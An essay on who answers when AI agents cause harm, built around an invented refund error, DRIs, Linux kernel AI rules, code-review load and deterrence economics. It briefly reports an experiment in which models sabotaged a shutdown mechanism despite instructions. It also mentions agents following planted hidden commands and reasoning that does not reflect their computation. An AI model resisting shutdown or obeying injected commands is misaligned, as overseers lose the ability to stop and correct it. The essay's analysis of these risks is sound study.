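# Human accountability for the work of AI agents

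## What it means to answer for an agent's action

Human accountability for AI agents concerns who must answer when software that acts on its own does harm. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps and acts through tools, such as an email account or a payment system, without a human approving each step. The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent, and the deployer is the person or organisation that puts the agent to work on a task. Some people hold that only a human can answer for what an agent does, because only a human can explain it, repair it and suffer consequences such as losing a job or going to prison. Others reply that engineers can correct software more reliably than anyone can punish people. Much of the disagreement is about what "answer for" means, which an invented case can help clarify.

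### Four hundred refunds

An online shop sells pottery on commission for thirty small makers and promises buyers a refund if a parcel takes more than five days to arrive. The shop (the deployer) has bought a customer-service agent from a software company (the developer) and connected the agent to its order records, email and payment account. At five one afternoon, Ruth, who works in customer service, asks the agent to go through last quarter's orders by morning and refund every buyer whose parcel came late.

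By eight on Friday the agent has issued 400 refunds, totaling $24,000, to buyers whose parcels had arrived on time. The "delivered" column in the order records holds the date the buyer confirmed receipt, often a week after the parcel came, but the agent treated it as the delivery date. The payment system then took each refund out of the maker's share.

The developer knew that its agent sometimes misread a new client's records. It recommended a payment ceiling in the manual but shipped the product with the ceiling switched off, and nobody at the company had seen this shop's records or was watching that night. The shop's managers had read the manual but left the ceiling off because using one would have meant paying someone to work nights. Ruth, like everyone in customer service, knew about the odd column but did not think to mention it. Her supervisor, Colin, was on call, with a screen that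 showed the running count of refunds and a button that stopped the agent. At eleven he saw 160 refunds, each for an ordinary sum, and went to bed. If he had pressed the button then, $14,400 would not have been paid out. The agent had access to the courier's emails with the true delivery dates but no instruction to compare them, and it would have stopped at a payment ceiling if anyone had set one.

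### Responsible, accountable, liable

Deborah Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, notes that writers on this subject sometimes use "responsible", "accountable" and "liable" interchangeably and sometimes give each its own meaning. The refunds show why it is useful to distinguish them.

People are responsible for an outcome when their duty, choice or control connects them to it closely enough that they can deserve praise or blame. Ruth is responsible for part of the loss because she chose the wording and knew about the column. The managers are responsible for more of it because they knew what the ceiling was for and left it off to save the cost of a wage.

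Being accountable means owing an explanation to people who can impose consequences. Colin is accountable to the shop's director because he was on call, whether or not he deserves any blame. Johnson borrows her definition from Mark Bovens, who describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a "forum". The actor must explain and justify what he did, the forum may question him and pass judgment, and he may face consequences. The director is Colin's forum, and is in turn accountable to thirty annoyed potters.

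Someone is liable when the law obliges them to pay or be punished, whether or not they were at fault. Under its contracts, the shop must pay the makers their share of every sale except those it properly refunds, so it owes them $24,000 even if nobody there was careless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, writers often confuse responsibility with liability, and so overlook much that is useful in the wider idea of responsibility. If the shop discussed only who pays, it could settle that question and still leave the ceiling switched off.

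Bovens's definition covers giving an explanation and facing consequences. People who have suffered a loss usually want repair as well, which means making good the damage and changing whatever caused it. Johnson recognises at least the second wish when she writes that, after an accident, we may want something done so that the machine does not behave that way again. Full accountability therefore means explaining, repairing and bearing consequences, and software is better at some of these than others.

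An AI agent can explain its actions only to a limited extent. Its log lists the records it opened and the payments it made, and on request it will write a paragraph of reasons for any refund. The log is evidence, but the stated reasons are further output from the same model and may not match the process that produced the refund. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary delegation, where a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters, listen to the answer and correct them. With an AI agent, the paper argues, nothing guarantees that such a conversation changes how the agent will act next time.

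The agent can also do much of the repair once somebody decides on it. It can write to the 400 buyers, cancel the refunds that have not yet cleared and correct the makers' accounts. The shop can add a line about the column to the agent's standing instructions, though the shop has to test whether the agent always follows it. But the agent has no money of its own to cover the loss.

Software today cannot bear consequences in any ordinary sense. The shop can switch the agent off and the developer can retrain it, but in both cases the people who own it bear the loss. The law currently has no other way to make the agent bear consequences. Krook (2026) notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an AI lacks legal personhood and, for the purposes of criminal law, a mind that could be guilty.

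Some proposals would change this. Johnson discusses Thomas Hellström's suggestion that robots able to learn would respond to praise and blame, so that holding them responsible would deter them. She finds that he equates this with reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and that his argument ultimately rests on people's tendency to treat robots as responsible, which does not show that they are right to do so. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposes a more practical scheme modelled on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. No one has to believe that the ship is conscious. A court could similarly seize an agent's operating funds or "arrest" its core software. The scheme makes most sense for the case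 the paper describes, an agent that earns its own server costs and keeps running after its owner has died. It would achieve little in the case of the pottery shop, since any funds seized from the agent would be the shop's.

### Approving each action, or watching

How much Colin could have done depends on the supervisory role the shop gave him. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's action, or who watches it and can step in; specialists often use the phrase only for the first job and call the second "human on the loop". The two jobs differ in what happens when the human does nothing. While Colin sleeps, all the refunds go out if his job is only to watch, but none do if he has to approve each one.

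Approving each action is safer than watching the agent work, but it takes much more time. At a minute each, 400 refunds would have taken Colin six hours and forty minutes, and the shop might as well have asked him to do the job himself. Baum and colleagues argue more generally that continuously reviewing an agent's individual actions destroys the autonomy people bought it for. Watching preserves that autonomy but catches fewer errors. Every refund on Colin's screen looked normal, and the error lay in the pattern, which became visible only when the potters rang. A supervisor's attention also drifts over a long shift. He can end up taking the blame for a failure he could barely control, a problem known as the moral crumple zone.

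Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human's work to before the agent starts. The agent's principal (the person on whose behalf it acts) would write down the rules, limits and values it must work within, and the conditions under which it must stop and call someone. Afterwards, the principal would read the logs and revise the rules. In the shop, an instruction to stop and wake Colin after 50 refunds would have limited the loss to $3,000 and given him a reason to look closely at a few of the refunds.

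This philosophical proposal has an obvious weakness, which is that rules written beforehand cover only what somebody thought of, and nobody thought of the column. A plain limit on numbers is less vulnerable to this problem than most rules because it works even if nobody guessed what would go wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Suppose the shop had been careful, and had set a ceiling and done a test run, but the agent had still done damage in a way nobody expected. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with some machines, there may then be no one it is fair to blame.

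Matthias began from the ordinary conditions for blame, which are that a person knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. Conventional machines fit these conditions well enough, because the operator can learn from the manual what the machine will do and so has control over it. The operator answers for the results if the machine performs as described, and the manufacturer answers for them otherwise. Matthias applied this even to candles. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is to blame, but if the candle explodes, the maker is at fault.

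It is harder to say who should answer for a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagined an office lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic, and one day leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor while an important meeting goes on without him. The manufacturer supplied a sound learning procedure, but the lift has since changed its own settings in response to traffic the manufacturer never saw. Because the lift learns by trial and error, it cannot learn without making some errors. Nor can an engineer easily find and delete a mistake in what it has learned, since a neural network stores its learning across many numerical weights, not as a list. The manufacturer could therefore neither foresee nor prevent the wait, and the people running the building had no more control over it.

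Matthias called the class of such cases the responsibility gap. He concluded that society must either give up these machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face the gap. He also considered having a human expert check each machine's decisions, but observed that if there were enough experts to do this, nobody would need the machines. His example was a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without a senior pathologist.

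The pottery shop's agent did not retrain itself overnight, so it is not quite a learning machine in his sense. Krook nevertheless extends the argument to AI agents. Neither the developer nor the user who prompts an agent can predict what it will do in every setting, because it may depart from its instructions by making a mistake, by pursuing aims that differ from the user's, or by following hidden commands that an outsider has planted in the material it reads.

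The main reply is that people chose to deploy the machine and can answer for that choice. Johnson argues that deciding to use a machine no one fully understands or controls is separate from deciding to accept that nobody answers for it, though Matthias's argument treats the two as one. People may make the first decision, but the technology does not force them to make the second. If a gap does open, she argues, it will be because developers, buyers, regulators and the public let it. Other writers she cites reject the premise that people can answer only for what they control. Strict liability, under which a party pays for harm without having been at fault, already holds people responsible for outcomes they could not control, and engineers may owe an answer for dangerous products as part of their profession. Baum and colleagues argue similarly for what they call strict moral answerability, under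 which the principal owes an explanation regardless of fault because she had the chance to take precautions before the agent began.

Matthias anticipated part of this. In a footnote he allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he called that "a different point" from responsibility for the executive's wait. The disagreement is about whether blame for a risky choice carries over to the particular harm that follows. The reply seems to me to face no difficulty over explaining and paying, because the shop can do both however surprising the error.

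The reply succeeds for those two purposes, but it is weaker on punishment. A shop that set a ceiling, ran its tests and still had a freak error took a risk, as every business does, and it is hard to say that anyone there deserves to lose a job over it. The managers of the actual shop don't have that excuse, because they declined a precaution they knew was available.

### Many hands

Saying that "the shop" chose leaves open who in the shop should answer for the choice. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that hands important work to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, revisits them for machine learning. The first barrier is "many hands", the problem of attributing moral responsibility for an outcome that many people caused. The others are excusing errors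 as inevitable "bugs", blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

The problem of many hands is nearly the reverse of Matthias's gap. In his cases nobody had enough control, whereas in the shop several people had some. The developer could have shipped the product with the ceiling on, the managers could have switched it on, Ruth could have added a sentence about the column, and Colin could have pressed the button. Each can truthfully say that the other three could have acted too. Agents add more hands because, as Krook notes, an agent's actions may depend on the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever tools and other agents return.

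Johnson answers that each party is accountable for its own contribution, and that investigators can trace an accident back to the relevant contributions. That works for finding out what happened, but it can leave the potters with four partial explanations and nobody who answers for the whole. This is one reason some companies name a directly responsible individual (DRI), a single person who answers for a project's success or failure.

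On Monday the director gave Colin a written warning, repaid the makers and switched on the ceiling. The developer pointed to its manual. Four questions make this case comparable with real ones:

1. Whom did others hold to account? The director held Colin to account, and the makers held the shop.
2. Could that person have changed the outcome? Colin could have saved $14,400 at eleven o'clock, if anything on his screen had given him cause. The shop could have prevented most of the loss with one setting.
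3. What was the consequence? Colin received a warning, and the shop paid $24,000, less whatever it recovers from the buyers.
4. Did delegation to software shift or dilute responsibility? It shifted the blame from the managers who had left the ceiling off to the man who had the stop button.

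## The rule that one named person must answer

The pottery shop's director chose someone to answer for the refunds only after the money had gone. Many people who build software think an organisation should make this choice before the work starts, and should always choose a human. They often cite a page supposedly from an internal IBM training course of 1979. According to the page, "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision".

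The evidence for the page's origin is thin. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) traced the earliest copy he knew of to a February 2017 tweet. The person who posted it said it came from a 1979 training course, and later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. Jonty Wareing, who had also investigated, told Willison that someone had found the page among their father's work papers. Wareing wrote to IBM's corporate archives, where an archivist searched several times and found nothing. The page may still be genuine, since IBM's branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. But nobody can now check who wrote it or what the writer counted as a management decision, and nothing connects it to any IBM policy, so the argument can't rely on IBM's authority.

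### What a directly responsible individual does

The modern workplace's version of this idea is the "directly responsible individual", or DRI. According to *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, part of the published staff handbook of GitLab, which makes programming tools, Apple coined the term for the one person ultimately responsible for a project. *The ‘directly responsible individual’*, a guide by the training company Bite Size Learning, includes an account of Apple in which the DRI's name often appears on a meeting's agenda so that everyone in the room knows who is responsible.

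At GitLab, the directly responsible individual (DRI) has the final say on a project but need not do the work. The DRI consults experts and every team that will have something to do, while everyone else hears about progress, often after the work is finished. The DRI doesn't have to follow people's advice, or even consider it. In rare cases, such as a change to prices or the terms of service, someone else may make the final decision. The DRI can argue against that decision for a reasonable time, but must then carry it out and still answers for how well it goes.

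In the pottery shop, a DRI for the refunds would have had to consult Ruth's team about the order records, which might have revealed the odd column. The DRI would also have had the power to switch on the payment ceiling. The system's main attraction is that the person who takes the blame also has the control, and Colin lacked most of it.

When a project fails, the directly responsible individual (DRI) usually takes the blame. GitLab's example is Scott Forstall, the Apple executive in charge of the iPhone's operating system, whom Apple forced to resign over its error-filled Maps app. According to GitLab, he lost his job after refusing to sign a letter of apology, so his departure followed both the failure and his refusal to answer for it.

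GitLab also holds that DRIs "do not owe anyone an explanation for their decisions". Its co-founder Sid Sijbrandij reasons that people will start hiding their projects if they have to persuade everyone who offered an opinion. That is a sensible reason to spare a DRI endless arguments with colleagues before a decision, but a poor reason to excuse her from explaining a failure to the people it hurt. On Bovens's definition, someone who never has to explain is not fully accountable. A company that wants a DRI to answer for its agents would have to limit the exemption to the time before the decision.

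### From "cannot answer" to "must not decide"

Willison (2026), in *Directly Responsible Individuals (DRI)*, a short blog post of July, applied the idea to AI agents. He thinks an agent should never be the DRI for a project, because the role "feels uniquely human" to him. His reasoning has three steps:

1. A project's DRI must be able to take accountability for its success or failure.
2. Humans can take accountability for their actions, and machines cannot.
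3. So an AI agent should never be a project's DRI.

Willison cites the IBM page in support, but its conclusion goes further than his and depends on a premise that the page leaves out:

4. Whoever or whatever makes a management decision must be able to take accountability for it.
5. So a computer should never make a management decision.

A directly responsible individual (DRI) must, almost by definition, be able to take accountability. GitLab's main reason for having a DRI is that the role leaves no doubt about who has the final say. An AI agent could also meet that need. If a company announced that its scheduling agent settles every dispute about meeting rooms, everyone would know that the agent had the final say. But the agent couldn't take the blame if a decision went wrong.

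An agent can do part of the explaining and repairing, but Willison's claim that machines cannot take accountability still supports naming a person as the directly responsible individual (DRI). If a company named an agent as DRI and the project failed, it would have nobody to question or dismiss. Its directors would then turn to whoever had appointed the agent, so that person would have been the real DRI from the start.

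The IBM page's argument relies on an unstated premise, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. This premise is weak because organisations often separate the two roles. A bank's fraud filter blocks a customer's card without asking anyone, and the bank answers to the customer. GitLab also separates them when somebody else approves a new price and the DRI still answers for carrying it out. So the fact that a computer cannot be held accountable does not entail that it must not decide. It entails only that a computer should not make a decision for which no human answers.

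A defender of the page could respond that the person who formally answers for the agent's work may have no real influence over the software. Kyle Kingsbury, a software engineer, calls people in that position "meat shields". If an agent makes 400 decisions a night and the named person has time to examine ten, he will take the blame for 390 that he never saw. That objection seems right, so the roles should be separated only if the person who answers can set the agent's limits beforehand, find out what it did and stop it. Where nobody can do those things, the old rule is safer.

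### At least one human entity for each harm

In 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a weaker rule in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. They wanted "at least one human entity" to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes, so that someone would always stand to lose from such a harm and have an incentive to prevent it.

This rule is about damage, unlike the IBM page, which is about decisions. It lets an agent decide almost anything as long as someone answers for the results, although Shavit and colleagues allow that some choices, such as a large irreversible payment, may be too important to delegate. Read literally, the rule would also have required nothing more of the pottery shop once it had repaid the makers.

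Requiring "at least one" accountable party leaves open which one. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late to get a refund. The model's developer could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have required approval for purchases, the user could have withheld permission to buy, and the airline could have required a human to confirm the booking. To address this problem of many hands, Shavit and colleagues want society to agree on basic precautions for each party, so that after an accident people can ask who failed to take theirs.

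For the rule to work, a victim must also be able to find out whose agent did the damage. The paper suggests giving each agent an identifier, similar to a business registration, that leads back to its user. Anyone about to exchange money or private data with an agent could demand the identifier first.

In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues extend the term "human entity" to corporations and other legal entities, excluding only an AI system on its own. For someone who has lost money, an organisation is usually the better party to pursue. The shop could pay $24,000, which is probably more than Colin could afford. It could also switch on the ceiling permanently, while Colin could only offer to check more carefully next time.

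In other respects, an organisation is less suited to being the one that answers. It can explain itself only through its staff, each of whom may know only part of the story. Nobody can send it to prison. A fine reduces the profits of owners who may never have heard of the agent, while the manager who left the ceiling off keeps his salary, and an organisation with no assets cannot pay at all. It therefore makes sense to want both an organisation and a person to answer. The potters hold the shop to account, and the shop needs someone on its staff whom it can hold to account. OpenAI's rule deals with the first relationship and Willison's with the second.

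### Correcting software instead of punishing people

The blogger Andy Masley argues in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that machines can be held accountable. He asks readers to imagine employers treating workers the way we treat software. One employer kills a worker who has become half a second slower at each task and hires someone faster. Another operates on the brain of a worker who keeps giving wrong answers. A third has a driver who ran over a squirrel, and uses recordings from cameras around the car to find the fault, then operates on the driver's brain and keeps him off the road in the meantime. Treating people this way would be monstrous, but it is routine with computers, and Masley thinks it works far better than what we do to people.

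He argues that when people say a computer can never be held accountable, they mean that nobody can punish it socially. But social punishment is only a means to better behaviour and less harm, and a clumsy one, since many people still behave terribly after others punish them. Engineers can monitor software continuously, withdraw it as soon as it misbehaves and retrain it. He sees no reason to want social punishment when these stronger tools are available.

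Masley's main example is a car from the driverless taxi company Waymo that ran over a cat in San Francisco. By his rough estimate, human drivers run over 75 to 150 times as many animals in the same distance, and many of them speed away before anyone can read the licence plate. A Waymo car is clearly marked with the company's name. Even mild bad publicity costs the company money, and its engineers can reprogram the cars. By contrast, he writes, a Florida driver who kills someone while drunk can eventually drive again if it was a first offence. He makes a similar point about people who lose touch with reality while using ChatGPT. Critics condemn OpenAI for each new case but rarely condemn the anonymous strangers who draw people into conspiracy theories online.

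Masley has a strong case on preventing harm. In the pottery shop, the payment ceiling will stop more bad refunds than Colin's written warning. The best replies from Masley's readers are about what people want from accountability besides preventing harm.

One reader answered that accountability includes being able to explain one's actions. A driver's memory of an accident may be partly reconstructed, the reader argued, but it draws on real mental processes, whereas an AI would produce a plausible story unconnected to its computation. Another reader disputed this, because engineers can replay a car's data and see what probability the software assigned to there being a cat in the road, which is more than anyone can learn from a truck driver. That seems a fair point for cars, but it is weaker for agents built on language models. Many of these agents write out their reasoning, but Shavit and colleagues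 warn that a model does not always rely on the reasoning it writes.

Another reply was that the public can see a punishment more easily than a repair. Everyone can tell that Andy has stopped driving if a company fires him, but they have to take the company's word that it has operated on him. This hardly matters with squirrels, since another dead squirrel would expose a failed operation. The reader's harder case is Alice, a recruiter who rejects every applicant whose name begins with B. Outsiders may never notice the pattern, and a company that doesn't much care about it, or finds the repair expensive, can make a token adjustment and say the problem is solved.

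A third reader described a health insurer that wants to deny more claims. A doctor would be hard to persuade, because she might lose her licence. The insurer could instead build the same aim into an AI system's targets, leaving no doctor to refuse. Others said that punishment deters people who have not yet done anything wrong, and that retraining a program does not.

These replies all point to the company behind the software. One reader observed that in the Waymo example the company is accountable, and Masley agreed that the car itself is not responsible, though he thought it made the humans in charge unusually visible. That concession greatly narrows the dispute. Masley shows that software is often easier to correct than people are, but not that its owners will correct it. They are more likely to do so if some human stands to lose something when they don't.

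### Whose name goes on AI-written code

Programmers have had to turn these principles into working rules because agents now write so much of their code. One of the clearest rules comes from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on servers and phones. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to a proposed change to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human who submits the change must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, sign it and take full responsibility for it. An AI assistant may find a bug, then write and test the fix, but it must never send anything itself.

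According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), the rule came out of a late 2025 meeting of the kernel's maintainers, the developers who accept or reject changes. They treated human accountability as non-negotiable and wanted contributors to disclose AI use. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a common position, promised to document it but did not commit to enforcing it.

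Disclosing AI use has proved the harder part. The documentation released with Linux kernel 7.0 tells contributors to name the AI tool and model in an "Assisted-by" line. In July, Jonathan Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a colleague's proposal to replace the model's name with "LLM", on the grounds that the names gave software companies free advertising. He added that at least one maintainer was already deleting the entire line.

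The kernel's rule closely follows Willison's principle, since the agent may do the work but a human answers for it. Yet a signature does not prove that the signer read the code carefully. Contributors mostly stand to lose the maintainers' attention. Maintainers may not reply to someone who reports a bug without a way to reproduce it, because they already spend too much time on reports and fixes that nobody has checked.

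Whether Amazon has a sign-off rule is in dispute. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) recounts that four serious incidents hit the company's shopping site in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from the checkout for six hours. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to approve every AI-assisted change. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false and told Fortune (2026) that these engineers need no such approval. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

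Internal documents complicate that account. The Financial Times saw two versions of a briefing, only one of which listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents. In a memo, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. NDTV, citing Business Insider, put these at roughly 335 systems. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Treadwell's memo and Amazon's denial are both accurate, but they could be if the company added checks to all changes in critical systems, whether or not anyone had used AI.

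The agent had given the advice, but in its public statement Amazon attributed the damage to a "user error" by an engineering team and to internal systems that let the error spread too far. It announced new guidance and mentioned no consequence for any individual. A compulsory signature would have helped only if the senior engineer had noticed that the wiki was out of date. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November Amazon had revised its guidelines for engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI they use.

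### Twelve minutes each

A person's signature gives little assurance if they had no time to read what they signed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before anyone merges it. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

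By the end, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025, among the 564 developers with at least three active months. AI probably accounts for only part of the rise. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they took up AI tools, and with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase, which is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them.

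The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed accordingly:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

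The share of changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes grew roughly ninefold. Throughout the period, reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment.

He and his colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers merged a similar share of pull requests as before, and the share that undid earlier changes fell slightly. But these coarse measures miss many defects and outages, and lenient reviewers would keep the merge rate up even if quality fell. The company was also unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools, so other companies may see smaller gains.

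Reviewers there did not simply approve AI-written code without scrutiny. Among changes by the same author in the same month, those with an AI label were no less likely to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. The more likely explanation is that there was too much code of every kind. Research elsewhere is mixed on how reviewers treat AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code, whereas He and colleagues found no difference in rounds.

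Code from people who run many agents at once gets the least human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Human colleagues reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, though this gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor. For people who run many agents, the rate was below 30%. Part of that difference existed before they had agents to run, since colleagues reviewed only about half of their work in early 2024.

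A named person may not have enough time to check all the work she answers for. Suppose one engineer answers for a group of agents that produce 40 changes in an eight-hour day. If she does nothing but review them, she has 12 minutes for each. The median AI-written pull request in the study by He and colleagues changed 66 lines, which she may be able to read in that time. But 12 minutes is seldom enough to discover that a wiki is out of date, or that a column headed "delivered" holds some other date. If she spends an hour on each of the four riskiest changes, she has less than seven minutes for each of the other 36.

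Her employer can hire more reviewers, limit what the agents produce, or accept that some changes will go out unread. He and his colleagues advise companies that choose the last option to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to track the code that people no longer read. The engineer should not then have to answer for those changes as if she had approved each one, because the choice was made by whoever decided that nobody needed to read them.

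## Dismissal, prison and time preference

An engineer who answers for forty changes a day has a reason to read the risky ones closely, because her employer can dismiss her if a bad one gets through. The threat mostly affects what she does before anything goes wrong. It works only if she knows about it, expects her employer to notice at least some bad changes, and cares about what she would lose. She must also be able to do the job differently, and still be there when her employer imposes the penalty.

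An AI agent can do the job differently, and anyone can type a threat into its instructions. It is much less clear whether the agent has anything to lose, or whether the system that acts today will still exist next month to be punished.

### Four purposes of punishment

Legal theorists commonly give four purposes for punishment: deterrence (discouraging wrongdoing by threatening a penalty), incapacitation, rehabilitation and retribution. Shutting down or retraining a model serves some of these very well and others hardly at all.

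Incapacitation prevents harm by removing the opportunity for it. A burglar in prison cannot break into houses, even if his sentence does not deter him. *The Incapacitation Effect of Incarceration* (Barbarino and Mastrobuoni, 2014) separates this effect from deterrence by studying eight Italian pardons between 1962 and 1990, which released up to 35% of the country's prisoners in a day. Shutting down a model incapacitates it completely, provided nobody else is running a copy. Cutting off an agent's access to the payment account takes a few seconds and incapacitates it partially.

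Rehabilitation makes offenders less inclined to offend again. Retraining a model attempts the same thing, but shutting it down does not. Engineers can test a retrained model on thousands of invented cases before redeploying it, whereas a prison cannot test an offender this way before release. A model can still pass those tests and fail on a case they didn't cover.

Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, so whoever did wrong must also be the one who suffers for it. Nobody has shown that today's models can deserve anything, or that dismissal or imprisonment makes them suffer. Replacing a model with a new version also does little to satisfy an injured person who wants somebody to be sorry.

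Deterrence is the hardest purpose of punishment to transfer to software. Punishing one person can deter others who hear about it. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, quote Samir Chopra and Lawrence White, who suggest that punishing one artificial agent would teach others, much as corporations take note when a court punishes one of them. Bhargava and Velasquez reject the comparison because a corporation consists of people and acts through them. One defence of corporate punishment is that it encourages shareholders to watch managers more closely, but an AI agent contains neither. Shutting down one agent would deter another only if the second learned of it, expected the same treatment and counted that as a loss. The agent's owner, who loses the use of something he paid for, meets all three conditions.

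Masley's case for correcting software is therefore strong where the aim is incapacitation or rehabilitation, but it does not address what would make anyone take care before the first accident.

### When a threat deters

Economists treat deterrence as a comparison between the gain from a crime and the punishment it risks. *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1999) assumes that people refrain from a crime when the probability of punishment, multiplied by how bad the punishment would be, exceeds what they would gain. How bad a future punishment seems depends on time preference, which is how much less a gain or loss matters to someone the later it comes. A yearly discount factor measures this. Losing $100 a year from now is as bad as losing $95 today for someone with a factor of 0.95, but only as bad as losing $70 today for someone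 with a factor of 0.7.

Let G be the gain, p the probability of punishment, L the loss in each year and δ the discount factor. A penalty that lasts ten years deters when

p × (δL + δ²L + … + δ¹⁰L) > G

Suppose a purchasing manager could take a $100,000 bribe. There is a one-in-five chance that her employer will find out and dismiss her, in which case she will earn $80,000 less in each of the next ten years.

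| Manager | Value today of the ten losses | Expected loss (one-fifth of that) | Does it exceed the gain of 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not discount (factor 1) | 800 | 160 | Yes |
| Patient (factor 0.95) | 610 | 122 | Yes |
| Impatient (factor 0.7) | 181 | 36 | No |
| Has nothing to lose (any factor) | 0 | 0 | No |

The patient manager refuses the bribe and the impatient one takes it, although both would lose the same salary. (Polinsky and Shavell count the first year of a penalty in full, whereas in this example the first loss comes a year after the bribe.)

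A longer penalty would hardly affect the impatient manager. If she lost 80 a year forever, her expected loss would rise only from 36 to 37. To deter her, her employer would have to catch more than 55% of such bribes or impose the penalty sooner. An immediate penalty of 800 would give her an expected loss of 160, however impatient she was.

None of this helps with a manager who has nothing to lose. The discount factor only multiplies the loss L, so if L is zero, the manager's patience makes no difference.

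An agent that had something at stake and gave future losses their full weight would be easier to deter than most people. In the example, a chance of detection just above one in eight would deter it. But an agent that pursues only its present task gives no weight to anything after the task ends. The threat of retraining next month would not deter it, although it might make some effort to avoid an interruption in the next five minutes.

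An experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), which Hu and Rong cite in *Some[Body] Must Receive That Pain for Agent Accountability*, fits that description. In more than 100,000 trials, several of the thirteen leading models tested sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and then completed their assigned task. The most resistant did so up to 97% of the time, even under explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Because the shutdown would have prevented the models from finishing their task, these results do not show that they would resist a shutdown once the task was done.

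### Evidence from offenders

The deterrence condition assumes that people know and weigh the penalty, which many do not, but it still yields a testable prediction. Polinsky and Shavell show that for people who discount the future, raising the chance of punishment deters more than lengthening the punishment by the same percentage. In one of their examples, a criminal has a 50% chance of a ten-year prison term and discounts each year by a factor of 0.8. The expected penalty is 22.3 units of suffering. Lengthening the term by 20%, to 12 years, increases the expected penalty to 23.3, while raising the chance of prison by 20%, to 60%, increases it to 26.8. They add that the first year may also be the worst because much of the humiliation and stigma comes early.

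An Italian pardon made it possible to measure how much offenders discount future punishment. Parliament passed it in July 2006, releasing more than 20,000 prisoners, over a third of the total. Any of them who committed another crime could have to serve the pardoned part of the old sentence on top of the new one. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different penalties for the same new crime, only because one had entered prison earlier.

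Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2016), in *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence*, followed the released prisoners for 17 months, during which about 22% reoffended. They estimated an average yearly discount factor of 0.74 from how reoffending fell as the expected sentence grew. At that factor, doubling a five-year sentence makes it only 22% worse to the offender, and doubling a ten-year sentence makes it 5% worse. At a factor of 0.95, the increases would be 77% and 60%. In the bribery example, a factor of 0.74 gives an expected loss of about 43, well short of what is needed.

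That estimate comes from people whom prison had already failed to deter once, and it varied widely among them. It was 0.70 for drug offenders but 0.99 for the best educated, who are probably a better guide to how an engineer thinks about her job. The estimate may also partly reflect prisoners getting used to prison, which would make later years deter less than earlier ones even for someone who does not discount the future at all.

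Other research links impatience with crime less directly. In *Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (2014) and its journal version, *Time discounting and criminal behavior*, Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues compared Swedish children's time preferences, measured by a survey at age 13, with official crime records spanning 18 years. Children with short time horizons were significantly more likely to become involved in crime. The association was about a third as strong as the one between intelligence and crime, and it does not prove that impatience caused the crimes.

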